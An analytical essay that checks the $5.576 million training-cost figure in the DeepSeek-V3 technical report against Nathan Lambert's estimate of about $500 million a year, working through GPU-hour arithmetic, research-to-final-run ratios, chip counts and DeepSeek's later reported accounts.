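# Nathan Lambert on the real cost of training DeepSeek-V3

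## What does DeepSeek's $5.5 million figure measure?

DeepSeek-V3 is a large language model that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released on 26 December 2024. It did about as well on many standard tests as the best American models of that year. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), released with the model, put the cost of training it at $5.576 million. Many readers took this for the price of making such a model. In *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, a blog note written around the time of the release, the programmer Simon Willison concluded that anyone could now train a model among the most capable of 2024 for less than $6 million.

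Nathan Lambert objected to that reading in *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, a January 2025 post in his newsletter Interconnects. He argued that the figure covers only the last stage of a long and expensive process, and that a year of DeepSeek's operations probably cost closer to $500 million. Lambert trains language models himself. At the time he worked on the OLMo models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit that publishes its models with their data and code. He left in June 2026, according to AI Engineer, and now directs Trillium Labs, a non-profit for open AI research. He wrote the post when the figure was still mostly a topic for specialists, before DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025 and technology shares fell at the end of that month.

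DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure measures the cost of the final training run, which produced the released model. It is easy to confuse with two larger amounts. The cost of developing the model also includes the experiments and failed attempts that came before that run. The laboratory's yearly cost is larger again, because it also covers salaries and projects unrelated to V3.

### How DeepSeek arrived at the number

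A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pre-training, the model works through trillions of tokens, predicting each next one, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to reduce the errors. The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, describes post-training as the set of techniques that make such a model more useful for practical tasks. For V3, DeepSeek used examples of good answers and then reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones.

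Graphics chips (GPUs) do nearly all of this arithmetic, and the industry counts and rents their time in GPU-hours, one chip running for one hour. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The H800 is the version of Nvidia's H100 made for China under the American export rules of 2022, with slower links between chips. The cost table in DeepSeek's report has three entries, to which the last column here adds the time each stage would take on the full cluster:

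| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Time on 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million | 54 days |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million | 2.4 days |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million | 2.4 hours |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million | 57 days |

Context extension is a short extra phase that teaches the model to handle longer texts, up to 128,000 tokens at once instead of 4,000. Pre-training accounts for about 96% of the total. DeepSeek needed 180,000 GPU-hours for each trillion tokens and trained on 14.8 trillion, which comes to 2,664,000 GPU-hours. Divided among 2,048 chips, that is about 1,300 hours each, or 54 days, which fits DeepSeek's statement that pre-training took less than two months. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a later paper by the company's engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), reports a speed of 272.8 billion tokens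 a day on 2,048 chips. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens also take about 54 days.

DeepSeek calculated the $5.576 million by multiplying the GPU hours it measured by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The price is plausible, but DeepSeek described the cluster as its own, so it may never have been billed that amount. At $3 an hour, the estimate for the same run would be $8.4 million.

Directly below the total, DeepSeek also stated that the costs cover only the official training of V3 and exclude "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one part of a design to see what that part contributes. For example, DeepSeek tested whether it could safely train with less precise numbers by training models at two smaller sizes on about a trillion tokens and comparing the results with ordinary training. The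 table leaves out the hours spent on those tests, as well as the training of the R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning during the 5,000 hours of post-training.

Lambert first wrote that "the cited numbers are not yet true". After a reader pointed him to DeepSeek's caveat, he added a note saying he mostly meant the public reaction. He still called it "deceptive" to assign a model a cost based on the market price of the chips used in its final run. That seems a fair criticism of how people used the number, but rather harsh on DeepSeek, which stated next to the figure what it excluded.

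### Is the figure believable?

Some commentators suspected that DeepSeek had understated even the final run. Outsiders can test this, because the amount of arithmetic in a training run follows from the size of the model and the amount of text. The usual rule is six operations per parameter per token: two for making the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four for working out the corrections. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. That gives

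6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 9.6 billion GPU-seconds, so each chip must have averaged about 340 trillion operations a second. An H800 can in theory do about 989 trillion a second on 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training, and twice as many on the 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek used for much of the work. The chips therefore ran at about 17% of their 8-bit peak, or 35% of their 16-bit peak, which is unremarkable. If DeepSeek had drastically understated the hours, the implied speed would have been close to or above the chip's physical limit.

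Zhao and colleagues reported a slightly higher speed, 385 trillion operations a second, or 39% of the 16-bit peak. The rule of six leaves out part of the work of relating each token to the ones before it. Including that work, they put the total at 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion under the rule. For 14.8 trillion tokens over the reported hours, that works out to 386 trillion operations a second. The figures are therefore consistent across two papers published months apart, though all of them come from DeepSeek.

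Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, ran much the same check shortly after R1 came out and found no evidence of underreporting. It estimated that the chips ran at 23% of their 8-bit peak. This is higher than the 17% figure because Epoch AI assumed the slower plug-in-card version of the H800, while Zhao and colleagues later described the faster one. Epoch AI thought the reported hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design, and that the run's high cost was what needed explaining.

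In *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), William Press, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, used general formulas to estimate that the training took 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, at a cost of $2.9 million. The hours are close to DeepSeek's, and the dollar figures differ mainly because Press assumed a lower price per GPU-hour. The match is partly luck, because two of Press's choices skew the estimate in opposite directions. Press assumed that most of the training used passages of 32,000 tokens, while DeepSeek reported 4,000 for pre-training, and this inflates the estimate. Press also counted a multiplication and an addition together as one operation instead of two, which lowers it. The estimate is good evidence for the order of magnitude but for little more.

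The best reason to doubt the figure was V3's quality. Meta's Llama 3 70B took roughly twice as much computing to train and does clearly worse on tests. Epoch AI attributed V3's advantage to better methods, since the Llama model lacks many of V3's design features, and thought better data might have helped too. Some also suspected that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which Lambert thought hard to prove. Doing so would help explain why V3 is so good, but it would not make the training run any longer.

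The number of training tokens is the one remaining input that nobody outside DeepSeek can confirm. Epoch AI could check the model's size from the published configuration because V3 has open weights, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. But the reported 14.8 trillion tokens is in line with other models of the period (Meta used about 15 trillion for its largest Llama). DeepSeek could have hidden a run several times as expensive only if it had used several times as much text or its chips had run far more slowly than it reported, and neither is likely. The $5.5 million figure is therefore very probably right for what it measures.

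### What the figure is good for

Lambert called GPU-hours very useful for judging efficiency, both in how well a laboratory uses its chips and in how much a model learns from a given amount of computing. He compared V3 with Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest open-weights model of 2024, which took 30.8 million GPU-hours against 2.6 million for V3's pre-training. V3 did better on most of the tests he cited.

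This comparison is fair because it sets one final run against another. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU hour, the Llama run would have cost about $62 million. The $5.576 million should be compared with that figure, which is far below the billions that large American companies spend on AI in a year.

Lambert listed five techniques behind V3's efficiency and thought it debatable which of them mattered most. For GPU-hours, it is fairly clearly the mixture-of-experts design. Most of V3's layers contain 256 small specialised networks, and for each token the model uses eight of them, plus one more that it always uses. Llama 3 405B uses every parameter for every token. Zhao and colleagues count 250 billion operations per token to train V3 and 2,448 billion to train the Llama model, nearly ten times as many. Since the two models were trained on about the same amount of text, this explains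 most of the elevenfold gap in GPU-hours. The rest comes from a modest difference in speed. On these numbers, Meta's chips averaged about 330 trillion operations a second and DeepSeek's 385 trillion.

The design requires a lot of communication because the experts sit on different chips. Each token's data has to travel to the eight chosen experts and back in almost every layer. Epoch AI estimated that the outward trips in the prediction step alone would have taken more than 11 days over the cluster's slower network. With the return trips and the correction step included, communication could easily have taken longer than the whole 55-day run. The problem is worse on the H800, whose direct links to other chips in the same machine carry 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 on the H100.

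DeepSeek's engineers therefore wrote their own communication software. They restricted each token to experts on at most four machines, so that more of the traffic stayed on the fast links inside a machine. They also scheduled the work so that each chip sends one batch of data while it computes on another, and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle the traffic. These measures keep expensive chips from sitting idle while they wait for data, though they don't reduce the amount of arithmetic. Without them, idle time would have cancelled out much of the saving from the mixture of experts.

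Training in 8-bit numbers also helps, because they take half the memory of 16-bit numbers and the chip can, in theory, multiply them twice as fast. But rounding errors can build up and spoil the training, so DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale, added up the results at higher precision, and left the most sensitive parts of the model in the older formats. In its tests on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with ordinary 16-bit training. Lambert noted that the real gain is less than twofold because only part of the model runs in 8 bits.

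With multi-token prediction, V3 learns to predict the token after next as well as the next one at each position, which gives it more to learn from in the same text. This adds some computing during training, for an extra layer that users can drop afterwards. The benefit is a better model for the same number of tokens, so it doesn't appear in the GPU-hour count.

Latent attention mainly reduces the cost of serving the model to users, which the $5.576 million does not include. To generate each new token, a model reads stored data about all the previous ones, and in a long conversation this data fills up the chip's memory. V3 stores a compressed version that takes about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3 405B. Related compression also saves some memory during training.

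Lambert estimated that only three to five other laboratories had done this kind of optimisation well. DeepSeek described its methods in unusual detail but did not publish its training data or its full training code. He argued that if it had, the cost could be taken at face value, because another team could have repeated the run for about that much.

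## How does Lambert get from $5.5 million to $500 million a year?

In his Interconnects post, Lambert goes through the costs missing from DeepSeek's table, roughly estimates some of them, and then gives a yearly total of $500 million without showing how the costs add up to it. The calculations below, for checking that total, use his inputs and, except where another price is given, DeepSeek's assumed $2 per GPU-hour.

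### Experiments before the final run

A laboratory can't afford to test ideas at full size, so it trains many small models and fits curves to the results. It uses these curves, known as scaling laws, to predict how a larger model would do. Lambert describes thousands of training runs on models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters. Some use about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found makes the best use of a given amount of computing. Others use up to a trillion tokens.

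The cost depends far more on the size of these runs than on their number. At V3's training speed, a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens takes about 100 GPU-hours, or $200. One with 7 billion parameters and a trillion tokens takes about 34,000 GPU-hours, or $68,000. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), a study of the speech model Moshi, found the same pattern in practice. Runs of less than one GPU-day made up 42% of the total but used almost none of the compute, while 13% of the runs used 89% of it.

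Lambert's own example is Tülu 3, an Ai2 project that post-trained Meta's Llama models. His team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on a recipe, and only one of them would appear in a table like DeepSeek's. Post-training runs are usually cheap, but a thousand attempts at DeepSeek's 5,000-hour post-training would have cost $10 million, nearly twice as much as the whole final run.

Lambert guessed that DeepSeek's pre-training experiments used 2 to 4 times the computing reported in its paper. He repeated the range around the end of January 2025 in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*, where he called it accepted practice for any notable advance and said it covers only the experiments. At $2 an hour per chip, the experiments would cost $11 million to $22 million, or $17 million to $28 million with the final run.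 DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could have done the experiments and the final run in 170 to 284 days, so this step doesn't require a bigger cluster.

Lambert gave no source for the multiplier, but it can be checked against figures his colleagues at Ai2 published later. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted the GPU-hours used to make Olmo 3, a family of 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. The final runs took 1.49 million GPU-hours and development took 6.85 million, or 4.6 times as much. Much of the excess came from the later stages of training, where the team tried many recipes for each short final run. In pre-training alone, development used 68.5% of the computing, or 2.2 times as much as the final runs, which is close to the bottom of Lambert's range.

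Older projects had lower ratios of development to final training. Morrison and colleagues had put development at about half the total for an earlier set of models, roughly equal to the final runs. For BLOOM, an open model from 2022, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) cites a figure of 37% for the final run's share of the project's energy, so everything else used 1.7 times as much as the final run.

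Lambert's range therefore looks reasonable, if perhaps a little high for pre-training. Whether it applies to V3 is less clear, since V3's final run used about three times as much arithmetic as the larger Olmo 3 model's. Small experiments don't have to grow in proportion to the final run, but DeepSeek was trying out 8-bit training and new communication software, and problems with those may show up only at scale.

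### Ingredients from other projects

The multiplier leaves out other projects that contributed to V3. Lambert's example is R1-lite, an early reasoning model that DeepSeek used to generate synthetic training data. DeepSeek had not published R1-lite's cost when Lambert wrote, and he didn't estimate it.

Ingredients such as synthetic data can be expensive. Ai2 generated synthetic data for Olmo 3 on a government supercomputer, using 4.9 million GPU-hours on AMD chips. Those chips are slower than H100s, so the hours aren't directly comparable, but Morrison and colleagues estimated that the work emitted 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 647 tonnes for all the final training runs. They counted this work separately from development. V3's post-training was much smaller than Olmo 3's, so its synthetic data may have cost little too, but nobody outside DeepSeek could tell.

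### The cluster

The largest step by far is from the computing used for V3 to all the computing DeepSeek had. Lambert thought the 2,048 chips in the report were probably just DeepSeek's best cluster for pre-training, and that it had many other chips in different places or with slower connections. He cited estimates of 20,000 A100 equivalents from the newsletter ChinaTalk and 50,000 from Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. These figures are the number of older Nvidia A100 chips that would match DeepSeek's mixed collection.

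From there he estimated that the chips cost "probably over $1B", at $30,000 per H100. Electricity and similar items would add more than $10 million a year for a cluster of 10,000 chips or more. He put DeepSeek's computing costs alone at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, at least.

These numbers don't quite match. At Lambert's price, a billion dollars buys about 33,000 H100s. But an H100 does about 3.2 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as an A100, so 50,000 A100 equivalents would be about 16,000 H100s, worth about $470 million. The most likely explanation is a mix-up of units. In November 2024 Patel wrote that DeepSeek had over 50,000 Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and the H800. At the same price, those would cost $1.5 billion.

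The yearly cost changes a great deal with the way one counts:

| Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 20,000 to 50,000 chips, all rented at $2 an hour | $350 million to $876 million |
| 20,000 to 50,000 A100 equivalents, converted to 6,300 to 15,800 H100s and rented at $2 an hour | $110 million to $276 million |
| 33,000 H100s, bought for $1 billion and written off over four years | $250 million |
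| 50,000 H100s, bought for $1.5 billion and written off over four years | $375 million |

The top row is a rough upper bound because it uses the H800 rental price for every chip, and A100s rent for less. The two rows for purchased chips are too low because they leave out servers, networks, buildings and power. Lambert noted that a proper estimate would use the total cost of ownership, which includes these costs over the cluster's whole life.

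He also said he didn't know whether DeepSeek owned its chips or rented them, which can greatly change the cost of a run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* puts BLOOM's final run at $1.99 million in cloud prices but only $0.8 million if the developer spreads the hardware's purchase price over its working life. A chip bought for $30,000 and run constantly for four years costs $0.86 an hour before power and housing. If DeepSeek owned its chips and kept them busy, even $5.576 million may overstate what the final run cost it.

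The electricity figure is reasonable. Morrison and colleagues estimate that an H100 draws about 600 watts under heavy load. Servers and cooling roughly double that. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would cost about $11 million a year for 10,000 chips and $55 million for 50,000.

### Staff and the total

The V3 report lists 139 technical authors. Lambert called this a very large team and thought that staff could easily cost over $10 million a year. Ten million dollars would be 2% of his $500 million total and only about $72,000 per person, which seems low for people with these skills. *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3*, from Creative Strategies, cites an Epoch AI estimate that research staff, including their equity, account for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing frontier models. Still, tripling Lambert's staff figure would add only $20 million a year.

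Lambert's estimate of "closer to $500M" is plausible, but it depends almost entirely on Patel's high count of 50,000 H100s. Those chips account for $375 million. Adding $55 million for electricity and $10 million to $30 million for staff brings the total to about $450 million, and servers and networks would make up the rest. With ChinaTalk's count of 20,000 A100 equivalents, the same method gives less than $100 million.

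Lambert added that the same operation could easily cost $1 billion or more in the United States, and that he knew too little about the cost of doing business in China to be precise. The American figure looks imprecise, since salaries could hardly account for the difference. Another $500 million would be $3.6 million for each of the 139 authors.

### One model or a whole laboratory?

Even if $500 million a year is right, V3's experiments and final training run account for only 3% to 6% of it, by Lambert's own multiplier. The rest pays for other research, running models for users, and possibly work unrelated to language models. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, mostly for trading. Patel said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the two still share infrastructure, and SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek Debates* lists trading among the uses of the chips.

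One can reasonably count only the marginal cost, which is the money DeepSeek would have saved by not making V3. High-Flyer had already paid for its older chips, and DeepSeek would have employed most of its researchers anyway. Marginal cost is also the relevant figure for a laboratory deciding whether to train one more model. But V3's marginal cost includes experiments done specifically for that model, so it is still several times the figure in DeepSeek's table.

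The case for counting everything is that no company can get to the final training run without paying for the work that leads up to it. Lambert argued that V3 would never have existed without plenty of spare computing power for large experiments. On the podcast he said that every company at the frontier has failed runs, and needs them. Patel added that the billions people quote for OpenAI include research and salaries, while DeepSeek's $5 million or $6 million does not.

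Neither approach settles how to divide the cost of research that serves several models. DeepSeek introduced latent attention, one of V3's memory-saving techniques, with its previous model, V2. One could charge the cost of inventing it to V2, split it between the two, or spread it over every later model that uses it. Costs are even harder to divide between V3 and the R1 series, because an early R1 model supplied data for V3, and DeepSeek then built R1 on V3's pre-trained base. Adding up the full cost of each would count some work twice. Accountants have the same problem with any process that yields several products, and they divide the costs by convention.

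Lambert's move from the cost of one model to a year of spending is therefore fair if the question is what it takes to be a company like DeepSeek, but it is a poor way to estimate what V3 cost, and his post shifts from the first question to the second. After Teortaxes, a pseudonymous commentator, pointed out DeepSeek's caveat, Lambert added a note but did not change any of his estimates. The investor Gavin Baker made much the same objection to the low figure in Fortune (2025), calling a $6 million price tag for R1 wildly misleading, though he noted that DeepSeek's paper had stated the exclusions.

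### What would it cost to copy V3?

Lambert expected followers to pay much less than pioneers. He wrote that once OpenAI had shown that reasoning models were possible, many teams would build the same thing at a tenth of the cost. Detailed reports like DeepSeek's make an expensive project less likely to fail because other teams can learn from them which ideas work.

Even with DeepSeek's report, another team would still have to reproduce the work. Lambert said on the podcast that data largely determines how good a model is, and that training code determines how long training takes and how fast a team can experiment. He thought that without DeepSeek's data, the cost of replication would be "far, far higher" than the cost of renting the GPU-hours, and that the same was true of the code. In early 2025 a team would have had to extend open tools such as Ai2's and hire expensive people to solve the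 same problems again. Lambert later asked listeners to consider how many organisations could afford a hundred times the "shocking $5 million number" to have the best open model. That comes to $500 million, his estimate for a year of DeepSeek.

In July 2025, in *The American DeepSeek Project*, on Interconnects, Lambert proposed building a model at the scale of V3 and R1 and publishing all its data and code. He estimated that this would take $100 million to $500 million over two years, mostly for computing, which is 18 to 90 times DeepSeek's figure. In a reply, *An Open Mindset* (2025), the computer scientist Ben Recht said that DeepSeek's model could be trained from scratch for under $10 million. Both estimates can be right, because Lambert's includes the research leading up to the training run. The ATOM Project, the campaign that grew out of Lambert's proposal, calls for several American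 laboratories with at least 10,000 leading chips each. Renting that many would cost each laboratory about $175 million a year.

By May 2026, Lambert was more confident about research's share of the computing. In *How open model ecosystems compound*, Lambert (2026) cited two studies, including the audit of Olmo 3, that put it at about 80%, with wide error bars. He gave V3 as an example of people mistaking the cost of the final model for the total cost. He also argued that Chinese laboratories save money by publishing their methods, because each can skip experiments that another has already done. If so, other companies paid for some of the research behind V3, and some of DeepSeek's spending has reduced their costs.

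Lambert's post ended by predicting that "in a few years" anyone would be able to train a model as good as V3 for about $5.5 million. His own team arguably did so within a year. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which lists Lambert as a core contributor, reports that the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 56 days on 1,024 H100s, or $2.75 million at $2 an hour. Version 3.1 took a further 21 days on 224 chips, which added about $0.2 million. It scored 80.6% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with the 39.2% DeepSeek had reported for V3. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 86.4%, compared with 88.5% for V3.

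The comparison somewhat favors Olmo, because Olmo reasons at length before answering and V3 does not. But Ai2 published the data and code, so another team could repeat the training for about $3 million. Ettinger and colleagues specify that this is the cost of applying a finished recipe. At the same $2 an hour, the 8.34 million GPU-hours Ai2 used to develop and train the whole Olmo 3 family come to about $17 million, excluding salaries and synthetic data.

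## Have later disclosures borne out his estimate?

Lambert wrote his post without access to DeepSeek's accounts. Later evidence supports him on research spending. At the companies that have disclosed enough to check, research costs far more than the final training runs, by a wider margin than he assumed. His estimate of $500 million a year for DeepSeek's costs has held up less well. DeepSeek's reported costs for 2025 are roughly $130 million to $170 million, though its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, may have paid substantial costs that those figures exclude.

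### The chip count

SemiAnalysis published its estimate on 31 January 2025, a few weeks after Lambert's. It thought DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper-generation chips, and put capital expenditure on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating the clusters at another $944 million. The estimate covers all the chips DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer.

This apparently strong support for Lambert isn't independent, because his total depended mainly on a chip count from Dylan Patel, the first author of the later article. Outsiders also can't check Patel's evidence. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that SemiAnalysis cited anonymous industry sources.

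SemiAnalysis clarified that 50,000 Hopper chips are not 50,000 H100s. According to CSIS, the firm counted at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, plus 10,000 of the older A100s. The H20 is a later chip for the Chinese market that does only about 15% as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as an H100. For training, the whole collection was therefore equivalent to about 28,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis also mentioned H20s still on order, so some of them may have arrived too late to be used for V3.

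The free part of the article gives no period for the $944 million, but it can hardly be the cost of one year. Running 50,000 chips for a year takes 438 million GPU-hours, so operation alone would cost about $2.16 per GPU-hour, more than the $2 DeepSeek assumed for renting a chip with everything included. Over four years, the same sum would be a believable $0.54 per GPU-hour. Servers and operation together would then cost about $640 million a year, somewhat more than Lambert's total, for a cluster that also did the hedge fund's work.

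SemiAnalysis was also confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its whole history. This doesn't confirm Lambert's number, which is for a single year.

### What other companies spend on research

The Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their filings disclosed how much they had spent on research compute, which AI companies rarely reveal. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an article for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) compared these sums with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the companies' released models.

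The filings don't list the final runs separately, so Denain and Wu estimated their cost from the models. They divided the number of operations needed to train each model by the speed of an H800, assuming the chip reaches 15% to 35% of its peak speed during pre-training. This gave the GPU-hours, which they priced at $1.50 to $3 each. They then drew 50,000 random combinations of these inputs to see how much the estimate could vary.

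V3 is a good test of this method because DeepSeek published its GPU-hours. With mid-range values (23% of peak speed and $2.12 per GPU-hour) and the 8-bit peak speed that Denain and Wu use, the method gives 2.65 million GPU-hours and $5.6 million for V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million GPU-hours and $5.3 million for pre-training. But values at the ends of the ranges give estimates from $2.6 million to $12 million.

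A company pays for most of a model's development before releasing it. Denain and Wu therefore compared each period's spending with the models that came out one quarter later. For MiniMax, they set spending from October 2024 to September 2025 against the models released in 2025. They did the same for Z.ai with spending from July 2024 to June 2025, and took the figures for OpenAI from an earlier Epoch AI study. The last column here applies each share to V3's $5.576 million:

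| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Other research per $1 of final runs | V3 at the same share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 | $58 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 | $45 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 | $25 million |
| MiniMax, without video models | $141 million | 12.2% | $7.20 | $46 million |

None of these shares is precise. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final training run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the video models lowers the share to 12.2%, but Denain and Wu call this a lower bound because they could not also remove video research from the total. Z.ai's share is probably too high, since its filing counts only fees paid to outside computing providers, not research on its own machines.

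The OpenAI figure has the weakest basis. Epoch AI took it from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024, which partly relied on projections. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which doubled the research cost to $2 billion. Had it assumed four, the total cost would be $7 billion and the final-run share about 7%. The final-run cost is also uncertain, because about $390 million of the roughly $480 million is an estimate for a single model, GPT-4.5. That estimate uses the middle of the ranges Epoch AI assumed for its training, which were 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and 90 to 165 days.

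Still, the errors would have to be very large to reverse the result. Lambert guessed that experiments used 2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run, which would make the final run 20% to 33% of the total. Of the four shares in the table, only MiniMax's with video models included is that high, so his guess was, if anything, low. The comparison isn't exact, because his guess covered only experiments, while the Epoch AI figures also include synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Those figures also measure spending rather than arithmetic. Research probably has a smaller share of the arithmetic than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail or researchers stop to look for bugs.

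The last column of the table, $25 million to $58 million, only illustrates what V3 might have cost to develop. A company's yearly research budget pays for several models at different stages, including some that come out much later. If the company is growing quickly, much of the budget goes to larger future models, which makes the current ones look more expensive to develop than they were. Dividing the cost of V3's final run by another company's share assumes that DeepSeek's research was typical and that V3 should bear a proportional part of the work it shared with V2 and R1.

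The same shares make $500 million look high for DeepSeek's research. Even at OpenAI's 9.6%, a laboratory spending that much on research compute would put about $48 million a year into final runs, more than eight times the cost of V3's final run. Adding DeepSeek's smaller models of 2024 wouldn't make up the difference. Either DeepSeek did far more research for each final run than any of the three companies, or much of the $500 million paid for something else.

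A laboratory that follows others may also need fewer experiments, as Lambert argued, and so spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of training on more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu thought three companies were too few to settle the matter.

### What R1 added

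SemiAnalysis noted in January 2025 that the R1 paper gave no training cost. It suspected that DeepSeek had left the figure out because it would have shown that the company had more chips than people thought. DeepSeek gave a cost of $294,000, again at $2 per GPU-hour, when Nature published the paper in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

The longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), breaks this down. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, on 512 H800s for about 198 hours. Training R1 itself took roughly 80 hours on the same chips, and creating training examples took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of V3's.

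The $294,000 doesn't include training the V3 base model, which brings the total to about $5.9 million. That total still leaves out some of R1's development cost, because DeepSeek first tested its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model using A100s, and the table doesn't count those hours. If the table is otherwise complete, SemiAnalysis was wrong to expect the number to reveal a much larger cluster, since 512 chips is a quarter of what DeepSeek used for V3.

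### DeepSeek's accounts

The first figures for DeepSeek's spending as a company came out on 26 August 2026. The Information, in *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*, cited two people familiar with the company's finances. Zhidongxi's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026), a Chinese digest of the report, adds what DeepSeek spent on infrastructure (server rental, chips and other computing equipment). It also credits the figures for DeepSeek's net losses to The Information, while Zhang Yaqi, in *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*, credits them to Bloomberg. DeepSeek did not comment.

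The dollar amounts below use 7.2 yuan to the dollar for 2025, the average rate according to Denain and Wu, and 6.72 for 2026, the rate implied by The Information's conversion. The last row adds revenue and net loss to give a rough total of DeepSeek's recorded costs in each period.

| | 2025 | January to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about 48 million yuan ($7 million) | 475 million yuan ($71 million) |
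| Net loss | 935 million yuan ($130 million) | 715 million yuan ($106 million) |
| Infrastructure spending | 1.2 billion yuan ($167 million) | 11 billion yuan ($1.64 billion) |
| Revenue plus net loss | about 980 million yuan ($136 million) | 1.19 billion yuan ($177 million) |

In 2025, DeepSeek's recorded costs were lower than its infrastructure spending, even though those costs should include salaries. This is probably because DeepSeek bought some of its equipment and is writing off the price over several years. For a similar reason, Ifeng Tech's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026) warns that subtracting infrastructure spending from revenue does not give the company's loss.

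Either way, DeepSeek's 2025 spending was well below $500 million. Even adding all the recorded costs to all the infrastructure spending, which counts some of the money twice, gives only about $300 million. But $136 million is still about 24 times the $5.576 million cost of V3's final training run. Lambert was right that running DeepSeek costs far more than a final training run, but his estimate of what the company itself spent in a year was probably three or four times too high.

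The 2026 spending is far above both numbers. In seven months, DeepSeek spent more than three times what Lambert had estimated for a year. It recorded only about a tenth as much in costs, so most of the money probably went on chips it will use for years, or on payments in advance. This doesn't vindicate his estimate, because DeepSeek had become a different company by then. It raised 50 billion yuan from investors in June 2026, in its first outside funding round, and it was serving many more paying users. Huang Tianyuan (2026), in *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱*, puts its staff at about 300, compared with the roughly 150 that SemiAnalysis reported in January 2025. (The summary above Huang's article dates the 11 billion yuan to 2025, which would make that year look about nine times as expensive as it was. The article itself has the right year.)

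### What High-Flyer may have paid

The best argument for Lambert's $500 million estimate is that DeepSeek's accounts may not include most of its chips. High-Flyer was buying chips long before DeepSeek existed. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who also runs DeepSeek, has said the firm had 100 GPUs in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. By mid-2022 it had spent over 1.2 billion yuan, then about $180 million, on two data centres, according to a Financial Times report cited by CSIS. Only four other companies in China, all large technology firms, had as many A100s.

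If High-Flyer still owns the older chips and lets DeepSeek use them cheaply, DeepSeek's infrastructure spending excludes their purchase price and its losses exclude their depreciation. The trial runs for R1 suggest that this matters in practice, since DeepSeek did them on A100s that probably came from High-Flyer's stock.

The size of the losses supports the same conclusion, if SemiAnalysis was right about the servers. Writing off $1.6 billion over four years costs $400 million a year, about three times the $136 million total DeepSeek recorded for 2025. Either most of those servers belonged to High-Flyer or someone else, or SemiAnalysis overestimated them. In the first case, adding the two amounts gives about $540 million, close to Lambert's figure. But that sum includes the cost of all the servers High-Flyer used for trading, and it counts any servers DeepSeek did own twice.

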